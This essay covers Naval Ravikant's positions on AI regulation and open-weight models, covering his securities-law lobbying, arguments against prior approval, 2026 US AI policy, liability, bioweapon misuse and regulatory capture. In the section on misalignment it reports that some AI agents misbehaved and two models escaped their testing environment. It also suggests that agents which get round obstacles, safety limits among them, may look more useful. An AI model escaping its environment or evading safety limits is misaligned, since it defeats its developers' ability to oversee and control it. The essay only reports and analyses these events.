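# Naval Ravikant on AI regulation and open AI development

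## Who Naval Ravikant is and the policy dispute he joined

Naval Ravikant is an Indian-born American entrepreneur, investor and podcaster who opposes government control over AI development. He suspects that the leading AI laboratories want regulation because it would protect them from rivals, and he favours models that anyone can download and run. He holds no office and has written no policy paper on AI. He has spent his career founding and funding technology companies, including AI laboratories.

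He came to New York at nine and later studied economics and computer science at Dartmouth College. *Avenging Angel*, a profile in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, traces his best-known company to a bad deal. Epinions, a product review site he co-founded, merged with another firm and went public as Shopping.com in 2004. It was worth $750 million after its first day of trading, but Ravikant and three of the other founders got nothing. They had agreed to let their shares be devalued during the merger, and they later sued, alleging that another co-founder and the company's venture investors had hidden its true worth from them. The parties settled out of court.

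Ravikant and a colleague, Babak Nivi, then started a blog that explained venture financing to founders, and in 2010 they built AngelList out of its mailing list of investors. The site introduces startups to "angels", individuals who put fairly small sums into very young companies. In 2013 it added syndicates, in which a well-known investor gathers pledges from backers and invests the pool deal by deal. The lead investor receives up to 20% of the profit, and AngelList receives another 5%. Primack (2014), in *A disruptor shakes up angel investing*, reported $87 million of deals in the first year of syndicates and named Uber and Twitter among Ravikant's own investments. His brother Kamal told the alumni magazine that the idea behind the company was to take power away from venture capitalists.

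Ravikant now runs a small company called Impossible. In *A Motorcycle for the Mind*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast he makes with Nivi, he declined to describe the company's product. He said that being an investor had not satisfied him and that people who only talk lose touch with reality.

### The JOBS Act

In the best-documented political episode of his career, Ravikant campaigned to get a law passed and then spent months asking the regulator to implement it clearly, so "anti-government" is too blunt a label for him.

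American securities law in 2011 was awkward for a site like AngelList. A startup that raised money privately under the usual exemption, Rule 506, could not advertise the offering to the public (lawyers call this general solicitation). It dealt mostly with "accredited" investors, people with an income of $200,000 or a net worth of $1 million. A website that brought the two sides together risked counting as a broker-dealer, which had to register with the authorities. Ravikant went to Washington to get an exemption for platforms like his. According to an admiring 2013 HuffPost post, the effort took six months, and more than 5,000 investors and entrepreneurs joined his online petition.

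The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act became law in April 2012 with votes from both parties. It lifted the advertising ban for sales to accredited investors, exempted matching platforms from broker-dealer registration on certain conditions, and created a legal route for crowdfunding, the sale of small stakes to the general public. It is unclear how much the platform exemption helped AngelList. Ravikant said that online transactions had been hard to offer before the Act. But the Heritage Foundation's *Entrepreneurial Capital Formation* describes the exemption as having limited value, because platforms that use it may not take payment tied to the sale of securities, and presumes that most platforms rely on other exemptions.

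His outlook is clearer in what he asked for after the law passed. In AngelList's letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that May, *Comments on the Jumpstart Our Business Startups Act* (2012), he asked for a single national standard, so that platforms would not face fifty sets of state rules, and a checklist of the steps a company's officers must take to avoid personal liability. In September he appeared before a joint House hearing. In *Written comments for the record*, Ravikant (2012) supported the SEC's plan to check investors' status more strictly when a company advertises publicly. He also urged the agency to hurry, since by his count over a hundred firms were waiting to offer crowdfunding and some might start before it was legal.

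His main argument there was that burdensome crowdfunding rules would harm the small investors they were meant to protect. He reasoned that a handful of startups produce nearly all the returns in the technology sector, and that under such rules those startups would raise their money elsewhere, leaving the public with companies that professionals had already turned down. He proposed lighter and clearer rules, with the safeguard that a sophisticated investor should buy the same security alongside the crowd, on similar terms. In the transcript from the House Financial Services Committee (2012), Representative Maxine Waters asks whether the SEC should move slowly and deliberately in lifting the advertising ban. Ravikant says yes, then adds that the ban needs modernising quickly because companies break it without knowing. That morning he had received a YouTube link to a rap video in which a startup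 asked him personally to invest.

All this suited AngelList, and Ravikant asked that third parties "like ourselves" be allowed to verify investors. But he also thanked Congress for helping "companies that don't yet exist", which normally have nobody to speak for them. This concern for new companies resembles his later suspicion that established AI laboratories shape rules at the expense of newcomers.

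He has taken different views on which level of government should make the rules. In 2012 he saw fifty separate sets of state rules as the problem. But in the May 2026 podcast episode *The Regulatory Frontier*, he said he would love to see a true experiment among the fifty states, with different regulations and taxes in each. Both proposals would make it easier to start something new, and that aim probably explains his thinking better than any theory of federalism.

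### The 2017 blockchain thread

On 21 June 2017, Ravikant posted *Blockchains will replace networks with markets*, a thread of 36 numbered tweets. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain together without a central operator. Bitcoin is the best-known example.

Ravikant argues that people cooperate through networks, which he defines broadly to include money, religion, roads and corporations. A network needs rules against cheats, and so far it has needed a ruler to enforce them. These rulers include kings, priests, corporations and professional elites. Each new member makes a network more valuable to the others, so the leading network tends to become the only one, and whoever rules it becomes very powerful. Markets are the exception, because they are open to all and reward merit, but they work only where people commit money. He argues that blockchains can remove that limit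 by paying participants in their own coin for work the network needs (Bitcoin for securing the ledger, Ethereum for computation), which lets participants govern the network "without a ruler".

In the thread, Ravikant lists corporations alongside kings, which helps to explain how a critic of regulation can be just as wary of large AI companies. He is also more critical of openness than one might expect, classing democracy and the internet as networks run by "the mob", which are open but inefficient and full of abuse. He admires open networks in which people earn influence by contributing something. A model that anyone can download requires no such contribution, so his later support for open AI does not simply follow from the thread.

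The thread's forecast has done badly so far, since corporations still run the dominant search engines and social networks nine years later. Its idea of merit is also flawed. If influence follows the resources people commit, people with more resources get more influence, and Ravikant himself told a Goldman Sachs conference that year that capital limits what people can do in markets. He also had a stake in the matter. In Farnam Street's interview *Naval Ravikant*, from his time as AngelList's chief executive, he mentioned being a small partner in a cryptocurrency fund.

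### What "AI regulation" can mean

Under prior approval, or licensing, no one may begin an activity or release a product until an authority permits it, as with new medicines. The opposite default is called permissionless innovation. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, popularised the term in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He used it for the view that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that society should deal with harms when they appear. He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, under which innovators must first show that their inventions will do no harm.

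The two views differ over who carries the burden of proof. Thierer's version allows an exception when someone can make a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether anyone has made that case for the most capable systems.

Those systems are known as frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. Users can reach a closed model, like Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service. With an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and then run and modify it. An open-source model, strictly speaking, also comes with its code and enough information about its training for others to study and rebuild it, but Ravikant uses "open source" for open-weight models as well. The distinction between closed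 and open-weight models matters most to a regulator, because a developer can switch off a closed model but nobody can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

"Regulation" is an equally loose word, and at least four different instruments go by it:

- Licensing puts an official decision before release.
- Disclosure duties let the developer go ahead but oblige it to publish or report certain things. The FRONTIER Act is an example. As introduced in the House in July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it called for model cards (standard descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.
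- Liability leaves the release alone and makes the developer pay if the model then injures someone.
- Export controls restrict which foreign countries or persons may receive a technology, usually on grounds of national security.

Someone can reject the first of these and still accept the rest. A believer in permissionless innovation may even want strict liability, because it addresses harm after it happens. The balance among the four has also shifted. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models, whereas CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, a form of disclosure.

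### Washington in 2026

During 2026 the US government moved towards prior approval of AI models, though no statute requires it. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which provides for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and an analysis in Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of one of the models, Claude Fable 5. The right-leaning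 Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both called the whole arrangement licensing in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills in Congress on 4 December, none of them law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, a revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for some of the harm their models do.

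### What he has put on record

In 2012 Ravikant wrote about particular sections of a statute, proposed changes to them and took questions from members of Congress. His record on AI, by contrast, consists of short posts and spoken remarks, few of them about a named bill. *The Regulatory Frontier*, a conversation released on 29 May 2026, four days before the executive order, opens with how companies use AI to write the documents that regulators demand. Ravikant mentions the regulation of AI itself only in passing, when he answers a remark about medical devices by complaining about the US Food and Drug Administration's approval process. He calls mathematics "the last unregulated domain" and counts AI as part of it. He speaks of the day when "they start regulating frontier models" but does not say whether he means licences, disclosure or something else.

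Conversation also makes it easy to credit Ravikant with other people's views. Four people talk in that episode, and Blake Scholl, the founder of the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, gives the clearest statement of permissionless innovation when he says that more rules should rely on enforcement instead of pre-approval.

In the February episode, he asked for some charity towards remarks like these, complaining about commentators who dig up a five-year-old statement and declare it false. He said that only people who have made risky predictions of their own are in a position to judge. That is reasonable enough for forecasts, but it is a weaker defense of his views on what governments should do, which need reasons however the future turns out.

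## The argument against requiring permission to build AI

Ravikant's case against prior approval takes up only a few sentences of *The Regulatory Frontier*, the May 2026 episode of his podcast, Naval. Max Hodak, whose company Science makes brain implants, had started to say that a medical device sold to many people carries unknowns, and that his company had run clinical trials and reported all the data. Ravikant interrupted him. This, he said, was why medicine had so little innovation: the FDA's approval process was "a nightmare". The two biggest advances in Silicon Valley in the past decade, AI and crypto, both came from his "last unregulated domain", mathematics. Once governments regulate frontier models and GPUs, he said, "that stops as well". (GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models.)

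Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Prior approval has held back medicine and other physical technology.
2. AI and crypto advanced because nobody regulated mathematics.
3. Rules for frontier models and GPUs would be the same kind of control.

He concludes from these that AI progress will stop once such rules arrive. Washington was already debating them. Two days before the episode came out, an article in Fortune (2026) described a letter from more than 60 allies of President Trump asking for AI models to be tested and approved before release. Trump had just put off signing an order that would have increased oversight.

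### Did the FDA slow medicine down?

Hodak is a useful critic here because he deals with the FDA and wants a good deal of deregulation himself. Earlier in the conversation, he said many rules were progress, citing cities without smog and rivers people can swim in. He thinks the main problems are that the rules are hard to understand and comply with, and that every letter from the government takes months to arrive.

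He also thought blaming the FDA was too dismissive. If the agency approves ten important drugs, its officials get no credit, but if one patient dies, Congress summons them and yells at them, so they delay. Congress answers to voters, who accept slower medicine in exchange for less visible risk. Hodak's company polls Americans about its future work because he believes the public will reject a company it sees as a bad actor.

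Hodak's point is compatible with the premise about medicine, and even explains why the FDA might be slower than it should be. But it weakens the idea that removing the regulator would fix the problem. Ravikant conceded this, telling Hodak he had "a deep point". He said that people like to blame politicians whom a majority elected, and predicted that if somebody removed the present rules, voters would bring back something very similar. If that is true of drugs, it is probably true of AI too, and AI would stay unregulated only as long as voters weren't worried about it.

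He replied that voters cannot see what they lose through caution. He cited a French entrepreneur who complains that the government absorbs 57% of GDP, leaving no room to create companies. Ravikant said the average French citizen does not notice the missing companies and knows only that the French are slightly poorer than Americans. He has a point about how people weigh evidence, since they can identify a patient killed by a bad drug but usually not one who died for lack of a good drug. But his premise is hard to test when the losses are unseen, because anyone can imagine as much lost progress as they like.

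A few minutes later, Ravikant gave another explanation for medicine's slow progress. He said there is "no private market in healthcare" because insurers and the government pay the bills. Laser eye surgery, dentistry and plastic surgery do seem to advance, he said, because patients spend their own money, and he proposed making the first 20% of everyone's income their deductible. The FDA has to approve the lasers that eye surgeons use, however. If a field can improve under the same regulator once patients pay, then the way Americans pay for healthcare accounts for some of the stagnation he had blamed on approval.

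Hodak's comparison with China supports Ravikant's argument more. Hodak says that one implantable brain interface is already approved and earning money in China, and that bringing a drug or device to market costs much less there than in America. But China still has an approval process, so the example supports making approval cheaper without showing whether removing it would be better still.

Blake Scholl of Boom Supersonic went further than either of them and called the safety benefit of certification a "complete mythology". He cited the Boeing 737 MAX, which passed certification even though a single sensor could override the pilots' control of the nose. That is a damning case, but we can't infer from one failure how many bad designs the same process stopped.

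### Is mathematics really unregulated?

Crypto fits the description only in part. Nobody needs a licence to publish the code for a new blockchain, but selling coins to the public or holding them for customers can be regulated. The US Treasury has applied its rules on money transmission to exchanges since 2013, New York has required a licence from many crypto businesses since 2015, and securities law, which Ravikant had lobbied to change in 2012, covers some coin sales. Crypto grew for a decade under those rules. One could reply that they regulate finance and not the mathematics, but a rule about selling access to an AI model might not regulate the mathematics either.

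His argument is stronger for AI, since American developers needed nobody's permission to train or release a model during the years he had in mind. But this does not prove that the lack of rules explains the speed, because software is also unusually easy to change. A programmer can alter a line, run the program, see within seconds whether it works, and send the new version to millions of people for almost nothing. Someone who builds engines or drugs uses up materials and time on every failed attempt.

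Scholl described the difference in Naval Podcast's *The AI Industrial Revolution* (2026), the full version of the same conversation. A turbine blade expands when heated, so its design has to work in both its cold and hot shapes. One part of that analysis used to take an engineer a day per blade, and a jet engine has about a thousand blades. Scholl says that software his staff built with AI now shows the results in real time, so two engineers can design a whole engine. Regulation played no part in either the earlier delay or the improvement.

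The two explanations overlap because regulation can itself make changes harder. Boom has to show that an aircraft will survive a lightning strike before certifying it, and Scholl said the test plan alone is about 200 pages. Writing the plan by hand took a couple of months, and rewriting it after a change to the aircraft took about two months. Engineers who face that delay stop making changes. Ravikant is therefore right to worry about extending the practice to software, where a month's delay is a much larger share of development time than for a drug.

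With AI, Scholl's company can now produce the lightning documents in minutes. Ravikant expects regulators to respond by using AI too, in what he called a Red Queen's race, where both sides must keep improving just to keep up with each other. He thinks companies may have the better agents, but that approvals could still take longer because entrepreneurs would send slow agencies more documents than they can handle. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the cloud company Vercel, was more positive about regulation. He said that an AI agent works best when it has clear tests to pass, and that reasonable regulations could serve as those tests.

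### Would progress stop?

Few of the possible controls on frontier models and GPUs resemble the FDA's drug approval process, which requires a company to prove through years of trials that its product is safe and effective. The US government has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so GPUs had been under some regulation for several years when Ravikant spoke, and American AI development had sped up during that time. Those controls limit who may buy the chips but do not stop an American company from building a model.

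China is a better test of prior approval, because its government requires developers to submit public chatbots for testing before release, largely to check that they comply with censorship. Chinese laboratories have still become the main source of strong open-weight models, as Ravikant pointed out in the June recording. They trail the American leaders, perhaps partly because of a chip shortage, so China's example does not rule out that requiring approval slows development, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that it "stops" development.

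American experience since June supports the same conclusion. After the executive order and the forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models that month, new models kept setting records on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles by combining many benchmarks into one scale. In mid-June, ProPakistani reported a new high of 161 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November. The best score therefore rose 13 points in five months, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

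A high score on the index does not mean that a model would do well as an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its staff. This shows a limit on what the index measures, but gives no reason to think that progress slowed after June.

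Still, five months of records are weak evidence against Ravikant. The government's framework is voluntary, and the withdrawn models soon came back. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The laboratories had presumably planned much of their autumn work, and bought the chips for it, before any of this began. The losses that concern Ravikant are largely companies that never get founded, which would not show up in the scores of the biggest laboratories.

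Light regulation did not stop AI development within months. Whether ten years of strict licensing would slow it badly is a separate question. The history of medicine, though ambiguous, is better evidence on that question than the index.

The events of 2026 give more support to another of Ravikant's complaints. He told Hodak that American regulation was "arbitrary" and "capricious", with a mass of contradictory rules that let an official pick one offender out of fifty to prosecute. An unpublished framework backed by a sudden use of export controls is open to that criticism, even if it delays nobody for long.

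### An experiment among the states

Ravikant's fifty-state experiment would, roughly, let some places do without caution, which is one way to find out what people lose by being cautious. He complains that federal rules and taxes now dominate everything. Under his plan, someone with cancer could travel to a small state and take any drug in development. The rule there would be *caveat emptor*, or buyer beware, and in his words, "you've got to do your research". He would allow the same for drones and aircraft, though he admitted that aircraft were a little harder because they cross a lot of areas.

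The plan is attractive because it would create the comparison missing from arguments about the FDA, and Scholl liked that everyone inside such a zone would have chosen to be there. But it seems inconsistent with Ravikant's complaint, minutes earlier, that a company can comply with one state's rules and violate another's. Presumably he would accept more variety among the states if the federal government withdrew.

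Hodak doubted that it would work even for drugs. Patients can already ask for unapproved medicines, and he said the FDA grants over 99% of requests that doctors make for a single patient, sometimes by telephone. The obstacle is supply, because usually only the drug's owner has a version pure enough to give to people, and the owner is spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a clinical trial. If a very sick patient outside the trial takes the drug and dies, the FDA may count the death against the drug everywhere, so the owner refuses. A permissive state cannot change that. Hodak would instead forbid the FDA to count such deaths against the drug, a narrow reform of the kind Ravikant used to ask for in securities law. Ravikant did not answer the objection.

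The plan has a deeper problem when applied to AI, because consent covers only the person who gives it. A cancer patient who takes an untested drug bears most of the risk, but the user of an AI agent may not. If the agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital's patients have not consented, and they may live in a state that banned the agent. Ravikant's hesitation about aircraft applies more strongly to software, which can reach every state on the day it is released.

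In June 2026 a German court rejected "buyer beware" even for ordinary users, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). It held Google liable for its AI search summaries, which it treated as the company's own statements, despite the defence that users can check the answers for themselves.

Opponents of prior approval could argue for protecting bystanders through liability instead. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains the appeal: a company that expects to pay has a reason to look for dangers before release. The White House also likes the idea. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reported that some experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue, and Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, called for three changes to that law. Kolt (2026) is more pessimistic,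 warning that monitoring and enforcement may not work well on agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret.

Relying on liability therefore does not avoid the need for legislation. Marcus (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* about libertarians who endorse lawsuits and then treat them as an argument against regulation. Liability is also limited because no reform can make a company pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Ravikant's remarks on the fifty states don't mention compensating outsiders, so it is hard to tell how he would deal with these problems.

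### "Unaligned humans with AI"

How much protection bystanders need depends partly on which harms are expected. People who study AI risk distinguish misuse, where a person directs an AI to do harm, from misalignment, where the AI acts against its developers' and users' intentions. On the February 2026 episode of Naval, Ravikant said he worried about "unaligned humans with AI" and did not really worry about unaligned AI.

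Ravikant argued that people run an AI only if it is useful to them, so the market favours AIs that do what people want, in a kind of natural selection. On this view, the malice of a malicious AI belongs to its owner, as it does when an owner trains a dog to attack.

The market surely does push in that direction, but it selects for whatever pleases users at the time. Ravikant himself said that AIs flatter people because most people want flattery. An AI that flatters its customers can be popular and still give them bad advice. Similarly, an agent that gets round every obstacle could look more useful than one that gives up, even though some of those obstacles may be safety limits.

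Later in the year, OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. Sebastian Mallaby, introducing CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, said the company had confessed that two of its models escaped from their testing environment. By August, the government and AI companies were devising secret safety measures together, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*.

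The comparison to a trained attack dog does not fit an AI that leaves its test environment against its developer's wishes, because that can happen without anyone being malicious. It would be unfair to expect Ravikant to have known about events that happened months after he spoke, and he may still be right that misuse is the larger danger. But misalignment now needs more than a passing dismissal, and the argument that users will select the AIs that satisfy them is poorly suited to failures that users do not see.

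A fear of misuse also does not lead naturally to permissionless innovation, because if the danger comes from people, it matters a great deal who can obtain the most dangerous capabilities.

### Biological weapons

Ravikant raised the hardest example himself in *‘Nothing Ever Happens’ Is Over*, a Naval Podcast episode released on 4 May 2026. He said that very few people used to have both the expertise and the access to make a biological weapon. He thinks even that was too many, because he assumes the coronavirus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, which remains disputed. He said AI will now do for such weapons what it has done for programming, and the number of people able to get them will be "hundreds or thousands of times" larger. He called this "a pretty scary thought".

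Some critics of regulation take this threat seriously. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer and prominent sceptic of AI regulation, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the use of AI in bioweapon research was obviously "a real threat model".

Suppose that one in a million people capable of starting an epidemic would want to. If AI makes a thousand times as many people capable, and the newcomers are just as likely to want to, there will be a thousand times as many would-be attackers with the means, even if the AI is perfectly obedient.

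Ravikant's multiplier is a guess, however, and his comparison with programming probably exaggerates the speed of the change. A programmer can run AI-written code immediately and loses little if it fails. An attacker making a pathogen, like an engineer building anything physical, needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and failed attempts are slow and dangerous.

He would free defensive research from rules. The same AIs can look for vaccines and treatments, he said, but regulation holds back "all the good guy research." He would strip names from medical records and open them to researchers, though he acknowledged that the privacy rules exist for good reason. He would also let people try experimental therapies and let healthy volunteers take a new vaccine and then deliberately catch the disease. This could show whether the vaccine works much sooner than waiting for people to catch the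 disease by chance.

Parts of this argument are sensible, and regulation does hinder defence in some places. *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, a policy proposal, points out that American law ties funding for Project BioShield, a federal biodefence programme, to a specific list of threats. Such a list is little use against a pathogen that nobody has invented yet.

But research rules are only one of the delays. Somebody has to notice the outbreak, identify the cause, design a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and get it to people. Design is already fast. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) says that mRNA technology can produce new defences in days where older methods took years, though its author discloses having co-founded an RNA medicines company. The later steps are much slower. Three scientists whose proposals appear in Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of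 biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024) want the world to be able to vaccinate eight billion people within 100 days of an outbreak. That means 80 million people a day, even if one dose is enough, while a contagious disease kept spreading.

Lack of funding is another obstacle that deregulation does not remove. An official who worked on an Ebola treatment at the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency told Statecraft that the work had to rely on government funds in 2011 because no company had a reason to develop the product before a major epidemic. The official also said that early government investment in Moderna proved valuable during COVID. A free market in therapies would speed up development of the drugs that patients want to buy today, which are seldom the ones needed after a future attack.

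In the same episode, Ravikant says defending against drones will be very difficult because the attacker has surprise and can concentrate its forces, while the defender is "always spread thin". A biological attacker has both advantages, so his view of drones also counts against a confident answer.

Ravikant himself feared that the reforms would "only happen in an emergency situation", and said that even COVID had not been enough, since the vaccines took too long. He also called the vaccines not that effective, although they prevented a great many deaths. He said that doom is easier to imagine than progress and that people must be "irrationally optimistic". That may be good advice for founders, but it does not make a vaccine arrive sooner after an attack.

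If the weapons spread first and defences are developed only in an emergency, then withholding the AI capabilities that help people make pathogens would allow more time for the research Ravikant wants. He does not draw this conclusion, though he supplies much of the case for it. The argument would not justify licensing every frontier model, and withholding these capabilities would do little about copies that people have already downloaded. But Thierer's version of permissionless innovation allows this sort of exception.

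## The charge that leading laboratories want rules that protect them

Withholding dangerous capabilities, even narrowly, requires somebody to decide which models have them. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to make that decision. Ravikant shared the proposal four days later on his X account, Naval (2026), with the comment "Regulatory capture by any other name tastes just as sour…" He gave no argument, and "regulatory capture" can mean several things, some much easier to prove than others.

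### What regulatory capture means

The idea comes largely from George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler claims that an industry usually obtains the regulation that governs it, and that this regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry may want to use the government's power to coerce people, which companies lack, to get subsidies, keep out newcomers, hamper substitute products or fix prices.

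Stigler thought established firms would often rather have barriers to competition than cash from the government. Under the oil import quotas of his day, Americans paid about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as pleased with $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry, and he pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed one new trunk airline since it was created in 1938.

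Someone who alleges regulatory capture may mean that a firm asks for a rule to block its rivals. They may mean only that the rule blocks rivals, whatever its drafters intended. Or they may mean that a regulator, perhaps honest at first, comes to serve the firms it oversees. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

The details of a rule occasionally reveal the motive behind it. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. It is hard to think of a road safety reason for the difference. Most cases are less clear. Stigler also found that states set stricter weight limits where rail journeys were short and trucks threatened the railways most. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, mention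 the innocent explanation that states with long rail journeys may have fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger.

They also think Stigler exaggerated. Within a decade of his paper, the government had deregulated airlines and trucking, and industries had fought many of the new environmental rules. Their most useful criticism for the AI debate is that he assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. A rule can help an industry and the public at once. (Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper, they note.)

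### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis models his proposed Standards Body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight. The AI industry would provide most of the Standards Body's funding, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open source. It would choose benchmarks, and models that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class".

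At first, developers would voluntarily hand over such models for up to 30 days before release, an arrangement close to the voluntary access in the June executive order. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

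The rules could apply to frontier models from any country, open or closed. Hassabis exempts all other models, "say from startups or academia". Pim de Witte, an AI startup founder, replied to Ravikant that the framework would barely affect startups. As the text is written, he is right about nearly all of them, since most build products on other companies' models or train small ones. His reply addresses the claim that the rules would block rivals, but not why Hassabis wants them or how the body would behave in ten years.

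One part of the plan does look like a cartel, because the body could coordinate a slowdown, and competitors who agree to produce less are normally breaking the law. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes this as an industry-wide slowdown, but the framework refers only to the frontier laboratories. If only the leaders slow down, their followers catch up. It would be odd for an incumbent to ask for that, unless the same slowdown also stops the followers once they reach the threshold.

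The better argument against the framework concerns how the regulator might behave later. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, an engineer's critique, objects that the laboratories would fund the body and help write its first tests. Hassabis says the body should "eventually" build its own tests, but he sets no date. FINRA is not an encouraging model either. In 2024 its member firms paid it $958.8 million in regulatory fees. The law professor Andrew Tuch reviewed its disciplinary cases from 2008 to 2013 and found sanctions against only eighteen investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered offering. The low count doesn't show how much misconduct there was to punish, but Tuch judged the system a failure.

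Industry money does not always make a regulator lenient. Drug and device companies pay nearly half of the FDA's budget through fees, yet Ravikant complains that the FDA is too slow. Stigler might have replied that slow approval suits companies whose drugs are already on the market.

Tech Trenches proposes funding the body with public money, having independent tests ready on the first day, and putting the method for setting the threshold into law or public rulemaking. These changes would address much of the worry about capture. They would probably not satisfy Ravikant, who in May objected to regulating frontier models at all.

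### What a rule costs a small company

A rule can protect large companies without anyone intending it to. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, a startup with $10 million in revenue loses half of it and may well close, while a laboratory with $50 billion loses 0.01%.

These figures are invented, and real regulation is less lopsided because many of its costs grow with the company. A laboratory with ten models has more to test than a startup with one. Tech Trenches cites a disputed 2010 study for the US Small Business Administration that put the cost of federal regulation at $10,585 per employee in firms with fewer than 20 people and $7,755 in firms with more than 500. By that estimate, the small firms paid 36% more per employee, which is a real disadvantage but far smaller than the gap in the example.

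Small companies also have reason to exaggerate the harm regulation would do them. While the European Union was drafting its AI Act, Cédric O, a co-founder of the French laboratory Mistral, warned that a heavy regulatory burden could put a company of about twenty people out of business. The EU passed the Act, and in September 2025 investors valued Mistral at nearly €12 billion. The warning may have helped Mistral, though, since France lobbied to soften the Act before it passed.

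Lawmakers can use a size threshold to spare small companies. SB 53, the AI law that California passed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If the $5 million rule had the same cut-off, the startup would pay nothing. A company just above the cut-off would pay 1% of its revenue, a hundred times the giant's share. The burden would then fall hardest on the medium-sized challenger, which may be the rival a leading laboratory fears most.

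An exemption also doesn't prove that the large firms failed to get their way. Stigler observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that the government usually gives them something. The oil quotas of 1959 protected the industry as a whole against foreign oil, but they let the smallest refiners import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%.

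Hassabis would set his threshold by capability instead of revenue, so the exemption for startups would become less secure over time. Tech Trenches cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the efficiency of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, roughly triples every year. If a model just above the threshold costs $100 million to train today, an equally capable one would cost about $33 million next year, $11 million the year after and less than $4 million in the third year. By then the $10 million startup could perhaps afford to train such a model, and would spend more on compliance than on training.

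Hassabis says the body would update its thresholds regularly. Tech Trenches suspects that the laboratories paying for it would welcome late updates. That is possible, but there is also a safety reason to leave the thresholds unchanged. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a startup trains it cheaply. If the body raises the thresholds to exempt small companies, it will stop testing models that it used to consider dangerous, which makes sense only if defences have improved in the meantime.

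California's SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Newsom objected that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. A regulator who cares about the danger will therefore sometimes have to test a small company's model, and it may be fairest for the public to pay for the test.

### Do the laboratories want to block rivals?

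Others made this accusation well before Ravikant's post. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that the government should consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. That September the venture capitalist Bill Gurley showed a headline about the testimony during a talk on regulatory capture, as Fortune (2023) reported. Gurley also said that Verizon and Comcast had used lobbyists to push bills through the Pennsylvania legislature solely to protect themselves from companies like Tropos, which sold wireless networks to cities. Altman's licensing proposal could have had another purpose, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

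The laboratories have a mixed record on actual bills. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI's opposition counts against the idea that the leading laboratories simply want expensive rules to keep others out, though OpenAI said it preferred federal rules and may have expected more influence over those.

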